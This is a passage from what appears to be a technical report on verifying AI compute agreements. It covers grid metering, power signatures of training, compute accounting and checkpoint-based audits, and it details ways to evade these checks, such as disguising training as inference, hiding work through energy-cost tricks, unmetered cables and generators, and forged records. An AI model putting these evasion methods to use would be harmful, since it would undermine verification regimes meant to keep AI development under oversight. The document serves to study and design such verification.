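Published totals also change later. Reuters' *US power use to reach record highs in 2025 and 2026* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expected consumption of 4,199 billion kilowatt-hours for the year. Two months later, the EIA's figure was 4 billion kilowatt-hours lower. Even this small revision was about nine times the 0.43 billion kilowatt-hours that the example data centre would use in its 90 days.

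Chinese statistics have a wider gap. The country's National Bureau of Statistics counted 9,716 billion kilowatt-hours of generation by larger industrial firms in 2025, more than 6% below national consumption, because the series leaves out smaller producers. Consumption is also growing so fast that one more data centre would not noticeably change the trend. China's average load rose by about 56 gigawatts that year, and consumption by information and software services grew by 17%, according to Huanqiu's *我国年用电量突破10万亿度 在全球单一国家中尚属首次*.

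### The same load at one substation

The example data centre is very large compared with the loads further down the grid. According to Parshall, transmission lines in the United States carry power from the plants at 115 kilovolts or more. Distribution substations then lower the voltage and pass on 10 to 100 megawatts each, through feeders that run to individual neighbourhoods. A typical feeder peaks at about 6.5 megawatts. The example needs as much power as 30 such feeders carry at their peak, which is more than a distribution substation could normally supply. The operator would need a connection to the transmission network and a large substation, like the one the Memphis utility was building for xAI.

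Electricity meters are accurate enough to reveal a site this large. Common accuracy classes for billing meters are 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%. At a substation carrying one gigawatt, a 0.5% meter would be off by up to 5 megawatts, a fortieth of the example's load. A company could therefore hide such a site from its own government only if the utility's staff kept quiet, but a government hiding one from other governments could order the staff to do so.

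An operator might try to avoid having a conspicuous account by stealing power. The utility can detect the theft with an energy balance, which compares the total of the customers' meters, plus expected losses in the wires, with a meter further up the line. This does not reveal a site that pays for its power, but such a site usually stands out as an unusually large customer. The hardest site to find is one behind the meter of a factory that was already a large customer.

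Parshall assumes that such a host would have to use at least five times as much power as the hidden site to avoid notice. In the example with H100s, the host would need to average 875 to 1,000 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses. With Rubin chips, it would need only 140 to 200 megawatts. Parshall estimates that about fifty industrial sites in the United States average 150 megawatts or more, all in well-documented industries such as refining, steel and chip-making. Inspectors could visit all of them. However, the factor of five is a judgement, and a host could offset the hidden site's power use by cutting its own production.

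### What utilities have found so far

Utilities have looked for hidden loads for years, mostly cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 97 megawatts. That is about half the load of the example, spread over thousands of buildings. The stolen electricity made up only a seventh of what the utility, BC Hydro, recorded as losses and its own use. The province required BC Hydro to estimate the size and location of unknown loads, and by December 2015 the utility had 9,116 measuring points on its network, whose readings it could compare with those from customers' smart meters.

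BC Hydro credits its smart-meter programme with cutting electricity theft by more than 80%. Parshall notes that theft had been falling since 2012, well before the utility began to balance whole feeders, so most of the early reduction came from the smart meters and from analysis of individual meters and transformers. Customer data can reveal small loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than about 3.8 kilowatts, a practice that led to a court case.

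China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining is less encouraging, because the government evidently missed many mines even though it controlled the grid and wanted to find them. In June 2021 the authorities in Sichuan gave local governments two days to close 26 projects that the state grid company had identified. Researchers at Cambridge saw almost no Chinese activity in their Bitcoin data for August, but China's share of global mining was back at 22.3% in September, which they took as a sign of extensive underground mining. However, miners can spread their machines over small sites more easily than the operator of a large training run can.

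In almost all of Parshall's cases, the customer was stealing power or running a business on a household account, so the utility had its own reason to investigate. A utility has no such reason to pursue a data centre that pays the commercial rate, so a regulator would have to order the search.

### Smelters, factories and cryptocurrency mines

Once a verifier has found a large load, it has to work out what the load is for. Most businesses close at night, so their average demand is only about half their peak. A data centre that trains models around the clock has much steadier demand. Parshall examined 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts, most of them at universities or in public use, and found only six whose average demand exceeded 90% of the peak in a typical month.

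Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines run day and night, so their electricity use is fairly steady. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. A verifier who finds a steady 200-megawatt load therefore has a short list of candidates and needs other evidence to narrow it down, such as the metal shipments expected from a smelter that uses that much electricity.

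Cryptocurrency mines depend on the internet, so cutting their connection can reveal them. When engineers in Dagestan, in southern Russia, cut the internet connection to two villages without warning, electricity demand fell by 3.2 megawatts as about 900 mining machines stopped. The same test would not reveal an AI training run in a single building, because the run would continue without a connection.

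### The power swings of a training run

The power demand of a large training run rises and falls rhythmically, unlike that of smelters and mines. The chips all process their share of the data at the same time, at high power, and then draw less while they exchange results. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes thousands of chips raising and lowering their demand together in this way. Inference may involve smaller groups of synchronised servers, and its power swings are smaller. A hidden site that only runs finished models, for instance as research assistants, might show no clear rhythm.

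Most of the detailed public measurements come from small clusters. In one recording that Parshall analysed, 16 H100s were fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further. They drew about 11 kilowatts for nearly six seconds, then 8.6 kilowatts for about four and a half, repeating the cycle every ten seconds. The swing was about 9% of what such a cluster would draw at the meter, including cooling. In the example, 9% would be 16 to 18 megawatts.

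The real swing could be larger, because power in big clusters can fall almost to idle between bursts. The swings can repeat as often as about once a second or as rarely as once every few tens of seconds. *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026) reproduces a surge measured at the start of training at a 50-megawatt American site. But *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) had to model the swings of the next generation of data centres because no measurements were public. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also relied on simulated data to test whether a meter at the site itself could detect training.

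Ordinary utility data cannot show a ten-second cycle in power use, because a commercial meter usually stores only the total energy used in each 15 minutes. Many instruments at the start of a feeder can send readings up to 60 times a second, but the utility would have to configure them and provide the data links.

False alarms are a further obstacle. Parshall tried a standard detection method on recordings from two Californian research campuses. At one, it should have produced almost no false alarms in 120 hours, but between 37 and 110 of those hours contained false alarms because the background from ordinary equipment kept changing. Thresholds learned from each meter's history did better, but even one false alarm per feeder per day would add up to 6 million a month across the United States. These tests looked for clusters of a few dozen chips at most, whereas the example's swings would be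 thousands of times larger, and only a small number of high-voltage lines could carry them.

A foreign verifier might detect such swings from a distance, because everything connected to the same grid shares its frequency. Training can set off oscillations over a wide area if its power use rises and falls at a rate at which the grid's generators naturally oscillate against each other. A sensor in an embassy could record these oscillations without anyone's consent, but finding out which of a country's many large loads had caused them would be much harder.

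### Batteries and software that smooth the swings

Honest operators also want to remove the swings in power draw. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) report in *EasyRider* that power can drop from peak to idle within milliseconds, which may damage transformers and generators. Their 10-kilowatt prototype combines filters and energy storage in the rack, and it kept the variations within grid limits without changes to the training software.

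Some commercial hardware already smooths its power draw. Nvidia's GB300 racks have energy storage in their power supplies, and a built-in control can stop a chip's power from falling below a set floor. Parshall calculates that the floor alone would still leave a swing of at least 10% of rated power. Software can also give the chips filler work during the pauses, which leaves only a dip of 25 to 100 milliseconds.

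Storage at the rack can hide more, because each swing involves little energy. Parshall's figures for 16 chips scale up to 9 to 20 kilowatt-hours for all 100,000, less than a typical electric car battery holds, although the equipment would have to absorb and release that energy at many megawatts. An operator could therefore use storage to flatten most of the swings in a training run's power draw, but not to hide its average load. Legitimate data centres also smooth their load to protect the grid, so a smooth load is no reason for suspicion.

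### Existing reporting duties

Governments already collect, for other purposes, some of the information a verifier would want. American utilities report their customers and sales to the EIA every year, but the form puts data centres in the same commercial class as shops and offices. The EIA's 2018 survey of commercial buildings, on which Parshall relies, has no category for data centres either. Texas went further in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which set connection rules for loads of 75 megawatts or more. The example data centre would exceed this threshold if it used H100s, but not if it used Rubin chips.

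The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive set a much lower threshold, requiring data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report on their energy use. This would cover every version of the example. But the directive allowed operators to withhold business secrets and exempted sites that serve only defence or civil protection, which would include a secret military programme.

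In 2021, China's planning commission ordered officials to look for cryptocurrency mines by analysing abnormal electricity use and checking large data centres in person. The order also banned small hydroelectric plants from supplying mines directly, an arrangement that would have kept the power off the grid's meters. The Chinese authorities therefore have ways to find undeclared sites on their own territory, but the order did not require them to share the results with anyone abroad.

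An agreement could build on such rules by lowering the American threshold, ending the military exemption and giving the verifier each site's records instead of totals. Ending the military exemption would probably be the hardest of these changes to negotiate.

### Sites that generate their own power

An operator can avoid most of these records by generating electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly simple way to conceal a data centre at any scale, and note that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generation may make it look normal. Many other sites already generate their own electricity. According to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), the American power sector will generate almost 4,390 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026, 2.7% more than in 2025. This puts the sector's 2025 generation about 155 billion kilowatt-hours below the total for all American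 plants. Factories and other businesses generated the difference, an average of 18 gigawatts, or about 90 times the example's load.

Burning fuel leaves traces of its own. If gas turbines turn 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, the example needs:

200 MW ÷ 0.40 = 500 MW of fuel energy

500 MW × 86,400 s ÷ 37 MJ per m³ ≈ 1.2 million m³ of gas a day

Supplying the site with gas would require a pipeline, whose operator meters the gas much as a utility meters electricity. Burning the gas would also release about 2,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day. Diesel would take more than 30 tanker lorries a day, which would look odd at a site presented as a warehouse. The version with Rubin chips would need only five to seven lorries a day, which would attract little attention at a large factory.

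Nuclear and hydroelectric plants need no regular fuel deliveries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to generate this much power in secret. It would still have to build or divert a reactor, and other states' intelligence services already watch for this.

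Wasil and colleagues mention a simpler option: putting the data centre inside a power plant, where fuel deliveries, cooling towers and high-voltage equipment would look normal. The sign to look for is a mismatch between the fuel the plant burns and the electricity it exports. A 1,000-megawatt plant that diverts 200 megawatts to a building next door burns as much fuel as before but exports a fifth less. Parshall makes a similar point about factories with their own generators. In the United States, grid operators meter what such sites export, and the sites report their generation every month, so a diversion would change figures that others can compare.

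A foreign verifier would need reliable fuel and export figures for every large plant. At a 5,000-megawatt complex, an undeclared 200-megawatt data centre would use only 4% of output, and the operator could blame the shortfall on poor coal or maintenance. Inspectors with access to the plant could find out more directly where the power goes by following the cables from the generators.

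## Using power meters to account for compute at declared sites

A state could avoid having to hide a data centre by running its secret project at a declared one, on some of the chips or for some of the hours. To detect this, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the verifier estimates how much computing a site did and checks that the declared work explains nearly all of it.

Counting the chips gives only an upper limit on the compute used, because utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to narrow the estimate: counting the hours chips were busy, estimating operations from energy use, and matching each workload to its expected physical pattern. All three need partial recomputation to confirm that the declared operations took place.

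### Counting chip-hours

The simplest method assumes that the operator ran its declared work about as efficiently as anyone could:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best utilisation)

Suppose a site reports that its 100,000 H100s performed 4 × 10²⁶ operations of 8-bit training in 90 days. The chips were available for 216 million chip-hours, and an H100 at its theoretical peak performs 7.12 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the verifier takes 45% as the best achievable utilisation:

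4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (7.12 × 10¹⁸ × 0.45) ≈ 125 million chip-hours explained

216 million − 125 million = 91 million chip-hours, or 42%, unexplained

At the same utilisation, the unexplained chip-hours could have produced another 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times a ceiling of 10²⁶. But an honest operator with slow software would look the same, because all 100,000 chips working on the declared job at 26% utilisation would also have performed 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

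The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization of 45%. Baker and colleagues suggest basing this figure on similar workloads and clusters, or on theoretical models of the hardware, and note that about 50% is already common in training. Assuming 50% raises the unexplained share to 48%, so more operators who are honest would come under suspicion. If the assumed figure is too low, an operator can hide computation. One who secretly reached 55% could finish the declared job in 102 million of the 125 million chip-hours that the verifier considers explained, and use the remaining 23 million for about 9 × 10²⁵ hidden operations.

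The chip-hours required also depend on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, the same declaration would require 250 million chip-hours at 45% utilisation, more than the site had. The verifier would then have to determine whether the operator had reached 52% utilisation or exaggerated its declared work. The verifier also needs to check the chip's peak speed, since a chip maker in the same country might understate it. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with known ones or scanning its internal layout.

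Meters on the servers and a timing test could help distinguish the slow operator from the cheat. The meters would show whether the chips were busy during the unexplained hours. If faults had left the whole site idle for 38 of the 90 days, the gap would disappear, because the method counts only active chip-hours. If the servers were busy throughout, the verifier could time part of the declared job on identical hardware. If the program also reached only 26% there, the result would support the operator's account, unless the operator had deliberately slowed the program. If it reached 45%, the operator would have to explain the remaining time.

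Low utilisation can also be a reasonable choice, for instance when an operator sacrifices total output to give customers quick answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. That would make slow software a less convincing excuse, but states may be reluctant to help a rival this way.

### Estimating operations from energy

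Every operation uses energy, so a verifier could try to work backwards from a power meter:

operations performed = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

This total includes operations that the chips performed more than once. During training, a chip first computes the model's guess and then works backwards through the same steps to find out how to change the parameters. It needs intermediate results from the first pass, and recomputing them can be faster than fetching them from memory. Model utilisation counts each distinct operation once, while hardware utilisation also counts the repeats. Their ratio converts declared operations into the number that the meter should reflect:

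operations explained = declared operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation)

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass adds a third. In the case above, the chips would perform 5.3 × 10²⁶ operations for the declared 4 × 10²⁶. A verifier who assumed no repeats would wrongly conclude that 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations were unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest the parties could agree on a maximum ratio. A ban on repeats would be simplest to check but would make training much less efficient. Inference normally involves no repeats, so the method suits it better.

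A much larger uncertainty comes from the number of operations a chip performs per joule. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, used to multiply large tables of numbers. It ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules per operation. Most of the difference came from the number format, but the values being multiplied also changed the energy per operation by a factor of almost two, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.

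An operator can exploit this by running the declared work on numbers that need little energy and spending the savings on hidden work. The total then still fits the declaration. Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit on how much the operator can hide:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free on the chip. The table shows the largest possible hidden workload at any level of declared use, as a share of what the chip could have done in the whole period. The assumptions in each row add to those in the rows above it.

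| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as real language-model calculations | 7.1% |
| The chip never cools down to its lowest idle power | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 can process twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. This figure is a worst case and may be impossible to reach in practice. In an actual attack, the team ran pairs of workloads with the same total energy and hid work equal to up to 41% of the chip's capacity.

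Rerunning the declared work helps only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which affects how much energy each operation uses. Otherwise the limit stays near 100%, and there is no deployable way yet to check the clock speed from outside. The 7.1% figure also depends on an assumption about what the cheat is doing. In the experiment, real language-model calculations used about five times as much energy per operation as the useless task of multiplying 8-bit zeros.

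These results come from A100s and the chips' own energy counters, so they may not hold for other hardware. If they hold for the 100,000 H100s, even 5.9% would leave room to hide about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and 41% would leave room for 6.3 × 10²⁶, as much as the entire secret run in the 100,000-chip example. An energy total is therefore useful mainly as a check on other evidence.

### Matching work to its power pattern

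The remaining method looks at how power changes from moment to moment. Each declared workload should produce a recognisable pattern, or signature, and the verifier counts the hours in which the recorded pattern matches:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the signature of a confirmed workload

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a list of approved power signatures, such as that of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B answering questions on 128 H100s. The signature should depend little on what the questions are about, so an operator could show that it was running permitted work without revealing its customers' data. An operator might still cheat by completing a declared workload in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual signature, a possibility that Baker and colleagues say needs testing.

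Most experiments so far have tried the simpler task of distinguishing training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. The dip occurs because memory speed limits this step.

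Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They split the parameter update into pieces, slowed the training down, mixed it with decoy inference, or mixed inference with brief updates to a small set of added parameters, a technique called diluted LoRA. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of training under each of the first three disguises, but only 48% to 88% of diluted LoRA, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the power dip raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98%. The disguises would also slow a secret project, since they cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

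The chips' own sensors can support the same kind of detection without extra equipment. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected readings of power, temperature, memory use and other quantities every second from nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. In the last round, the attacker could inspect the previous classifier, and the new one caught 43% to 87% of disguises it had not been trained on.

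Training on several chips was harder to disguise. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of it on servers with up to eight chips, even when the disguises were unfamiliar to their classifier. This is encouraging because large training runs need thousands of chips. However, the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings that contained no training. At an honest site with 100,000 chips, that would mean about 3,000 false alarms at any moment, so a verifier would have to look for alarms that persist across many connected chips. The results assume that the operator cannot forge the readings, and preventing forgery would require protected meters built into the chips.

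### Checking for anything undeclared

A classifier trained on known disguises may miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this problem by checking whether the work matched the declaration. He recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU while it read prompts, generated answers and stood idle, and set his software to flag anything that differed from these recordings. The software had no examples of training to learn from, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid between periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

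The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor with the same error rate, the verifier would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Even that rate is uncertain, because the chip ran inference for less than half an hour of the test and was idle for the rest. Kimpson also used a single small model. A commercial site runs many models under changing demand, and the verifier would need a recording of each model.

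Faulty recordings can make the check useless. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of later idle time, so a verifier would have noticed the mistake. Other errors produced no warning. He set the alarm threshold using a separate set of 340 windows of declared work. Adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to this set raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed every window of the best-disguised run. The monitor still detected ordinary training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem.

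An operator could defeat the check by running a little training while the verifier makes its recordings. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days and test the monitor with training that closely resembles declared work. An alarm would still show only that the chip was doing something undeclared. The undeclared work might be a scientific calculation that someone forgot to report, so inspectors would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

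Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his recordings. The version trained on disguises mistook all prompt reading for training. The version trained without them rarely made that mistake but missed a training run that shared the chip with inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's good results may therefore depend on their chip, workloads or measuring equipment, which is a reason to test such methods at real data centres before relying on them.

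### From one chip to a whole site

Nobody has yet published a comparable test against disguised training with an external meter at a large data centre, but Kimpson and colleagues simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their software looks for the power fluctuations of training, which repeat about once a second, and tracks them as they speed up or slow down. Within five minutes, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at sites that had declared inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, and ordinary commercial meters are far too slow to do this.

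Greatly varying the amount of work between parameter updates was the only one of eight disguises that could hide most five-minute windows, and its most effective version hid 73% of them. Over a whole day, the software still detected 87% of these runs, but it would never have detected about one in eight, however long the monitoring lasted. The disguise also makes learning less efficient, requiring 93% more compute to reach the same result in a small training experiment. At that rate, a secret programme that could hide 6 × 10²⁶ operations would achieve only about as much as an ordinary run using 3 × 10²⁶.

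The method would be less helpful for the 42% gap. That site had declared a training run, so the verifier would expect a training rhythm and would need to know whether there was a second one. Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of questions, also has a regular rhythm, and so does the power control of some chips. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each site's known rhythms, but an operator who knew the list could imitate one of them.

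Network traffic might show more directly whether a site is running one job or two. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs on a commercial training platform and uses records from the switches that connect the platform's servers. Chips working on the same model exchange data, so the software groups chips that communicate with each other. From one minute of records, it identified all the training jobs and how each divided its work among the chips. The published example covers 2,880 chips.

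In the case above, such records could show whether all 100,000 chips belonged to the declared job or 42,000 of them formed a separate group. But Jiang and colleagues built their system to diagnose slow training for cooperative customers, and their accuracy figure comes from ordinary training jobs. A cheating operator might send meaningless data between the groups to make them look like one. It also controls the switches and could alter the records, so the verifier would need network taps that both sides trust.

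### Where to put the meters

A meter on a building's main supply is easy to install, but it also measures the power used by everything other than the AI chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), so 100,000 of them account for 70 of the 175 to 200 megawatts that the example site needs. The verifier has to estimate the rest and subtract it. The table shows how many chips running at full power a 10% error in that estimate could hide.

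| Position of the meter | Meters needed | Power not drawn by AI chips | Chips hidden by a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | A few | 105–130 MW | 15,000–19,000 |
| Rack or server | Up to 12,500 | 58 MW | 8,200 |
| Chip | 100,000 | None | None |

The meters add much less error. A billing meter accurate to 0.5% could be off by one megawatt at this site, which is about as much power as 1,400 chips use. Laboratory instruments are more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes one, used on a server with four H100s, with an error of 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range.

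The sensors inside the chips are less accurate. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia chips and found errors of about 5%, or 35 watts for an H100 at full power. On the A100 and H100, the sensors sampled only a quarter of the running time, so they could miss large changes in power during the rest. *PowerSensor3* (2025) lists averaged values and slow sampling as common problems with built-in sensors, and presents an external device as an alternative.

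Metering becomes more expensive and intrusive as the meters move closer to the chips. To meter the building, the verifier needs access to the incoming cables. To meter the servers, it needs access to the halls, where it could fit meters to the power distribution units. Baker and colleagues point out that measuring each chip precisely may require redesigned servers with an extra component between every chip and its power supply. The clamp used on the H200 is simpler, but it does not register steady current and misses the power that reaches the chip through its slot on the circuit board, so it can reveal patterns but cannot measure total energy.

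Fast sensors close to a chip may also reveal commercial or military secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of AI models. An inspected party would have good reason to refuse such a sensor if the sensor's readings left the building. Slower sampling might reduce the risk, and Gargiulo and Kulp lost little accuracy when they cut their sampling rate by a factor of 256. Server meters look like the best compromise for most sites, since they show which machines are busy and avoid most of the uncertainty about cooling.

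### Tampering, hidden cables and generators

A meter is useful only if all the power flows through it. An operator could run a second cable to some servers, or supply them from an unmetered backup generator, and those servers would appear idle while working at full speed. Powering the 42,000 chips in the unexplained part of the worked case this way would take about 54 megawatts. Inspectors could look for the cables, and the operator would still have to remove the heat. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the meter readings with the site's cooling, electrical equipment and heat emissions.

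The operator might also open the meters or change their readings. Baker and colleagues recommend cameras and enclosures that reveal tampering. If the verifier takes only occasional readings, it should take them at random times so that the operator cannot pause hidden work just beforehand. To protect the site's secrets, inspectors could read the logs on the premises under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The owner could also take apart a random sample of the devices to check that they contain nothing beyond the agreed sensors.

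A battery that smooths a site's power swings also hides the rhythm of training from a meter upstream, even without tampering. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, because its charging would follow the same rhythm as the training. This works for a battery that serves a whole building or row of racks, but when the storage is inside the rack, as in Nvidia's GB300 systems, the meter has to be inside the rack too.

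## Auditing declared training runs and model architectures

Compute accounting works only if the declared work took place. The operator with 91 million unexplained chip-hours could account for them by declaring a second, invented training run, and the power readings would then match the declarations. Baker and colleagues therefore combine the meters with partial recomputation, in which the verifier reruns randomly chosen parts of the declared work and checks whether the results match those reported.

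The method grew out of proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model. In 2023 Shavit applied the idea to rules on large training runs, and Choi and colleagues extended it to prove which data a model was trained on.

### Committing to a record

Training software regularly saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the training code and the next stretch of data can repeat the calculation and should arrive at the next checkpoint. The operator therefore records the code, the data in the order it was used, and all the checkpoints, so that the verifier can test the declared run.

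Companies would not hand these files to a rival state, so they send hashes instead. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The verifier learns nothing useful about a file from its hash, but if the verifier later asks for a particular checkpoint, the company can only satisfy the request with the file it originally hashed.

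Hashes prevent later changes to a record, but they do not show that the record is true. An operator could forge a checkpoint, hash it, and present it when the auditor asks. The date of a hash does show that the file existed by then. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could also send the operator a number to use in its calculations, so that any result that depends on the number must have been produced after the number was sent. Together, the two steps would make it harder to fabricate a history after the fact.

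### Choosing the pieces

Once the verifier has the hashes, the auditor picks pieces at random, each being the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints. The order matters, because an operator that knew the selection in advance could do only those pieces honestly. If a share f of all pieces is false, a random piece is genuine with probability 1 − f, and n random pieces are all genuine with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one false piece is therefore:

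P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the pieces are false, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false piece. For the same chance, the auditor needs to sample about 300 pieces if 1% are false and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. These numbers do not grow with the amount of computing under audit, as Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

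The length of each piece does affect the cost. Suppose an operator declares a 90-day run on 100,000 H100s and saves a checkpoint every minute. That makes 129,600 pieces of about 1,667 chip-hours each:

60 × 1,667 ≈ 100,000 chip-hours, or 0.05% of the run

A cluster of 1,000 H100s could repeat the 60 pieces in about four days. If checkpoints were hourly, it would need 250 days to repeat the same number. But frequent checkpoints need a lot of storage. At one terabyte each, the minute-by-minute checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would fill about 130 petabytes, and the other data needed to resume a run would multiply that several times. The operator could instead hash a checkpoint every minute, keep only one an hour, and recalculate the missing ones on request, provided it could reproduce them exactly.

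To hide a large violation, an operator would have to declare many false pieces of work. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 16% of the 100,000-chip site's computing over 90 days, so the operator would have to invent that share of its declared work. Auditors would need fewer than 20 random samples of the declared work to have a 95% chance of including at least one false piece.

These figures all depend on every false piece failing when the auditor repeats it. If false pieces failed only half the time, the auditor would need about twice as many samples, and if the operator could make them pass reliably, no number of samples would be enough.

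### Why honest results differ

Genuine pieces may also fail, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers can affect the rounded total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

AI chips split long sums among thousands of arithmetic units, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how the operator divides the work. A cluster of 1,000 chips would divide the work differently from a site with 100,000, so even an honest operator's results would differ from the repeat in the last digits. These differences can grow during training because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

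The auditor could accept small differences. According to Baker and colleagues, the variation between honest repeats was small compared with the signs of cheating in some of Choi's training experiments. But a tolerance gives the operator an excuse for mismatches and leaves digits that nobody can check, which a cheat could use to smuggle data out of a site.

Cankaya would avoid the tolerance by reproducing the original rounding. For inference, the operator records the chip type, the exact model, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes while the system is running. With this record, other hardware can add the numbers in the original order. Cankaya demonstrated this with a four-billion-parameter model, but the program was an unoptimised proof of concept, so the overhead for a trillion-parameter model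 is unclear.

Another approach is to fix the order of the sums in advance. *Verde* (2025), a system for settling disputes over machine-learning results, does this and produced identical results on several types of Nvidia chip. It used 32-bit numbers, which would make large-scale training much slower than it is with the 8-bit format.

### Repeating secret work

To repeat part of a training run, the auditor needs the checkpoint, code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The usual proposal is a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides secure. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and runs the machines, while the inspected party guards the surrounding room and controls everything that leaves it. The files can be loaded onto the cluster, but only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", can leave.

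The verifier may need the same type of chip that the operator used, and the inspected party's own industry may have made that chip. Such a chip could contain hidden functions that falsify the audit. The verifier could ask the operator to adapt its code to chips from a supplier the verifier trusts. The verifier could also simulate the suspect chip in software, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated the computational overhead at about a factor of 10,000, so simulation would be practical only for very small tests.

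Cankaya proposes placing at least three small clusters inside the operator's data centre, one each for the inspected party, the verifier and a third party. The clusters receive the same files and repeat the same work, and a result leaves the room only if they all agree. The design does not require any chip that both sides trust. Both sides have to inspect only simple optical parts, such as glass splitters that copy a signal and devices that let light through in only one direction. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust for nuclear inspections, and he argues that they succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

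Each party would still need fast AI chips to repeat the work, and those are too complex to secure completely. Cankaya therefore pairs them with a much simpler device that sends them the inputs but withholds the operator's reported result, so a compromised chip could not fake a match by copying that result.

The design is meant to use parts already on the market, to take weeks or months to install, and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. It is still a working draft. One missing part is a tamper-resistant device that removes hidden signals from network traffic; the best existing version runs on a reprogrammed commercial switch.

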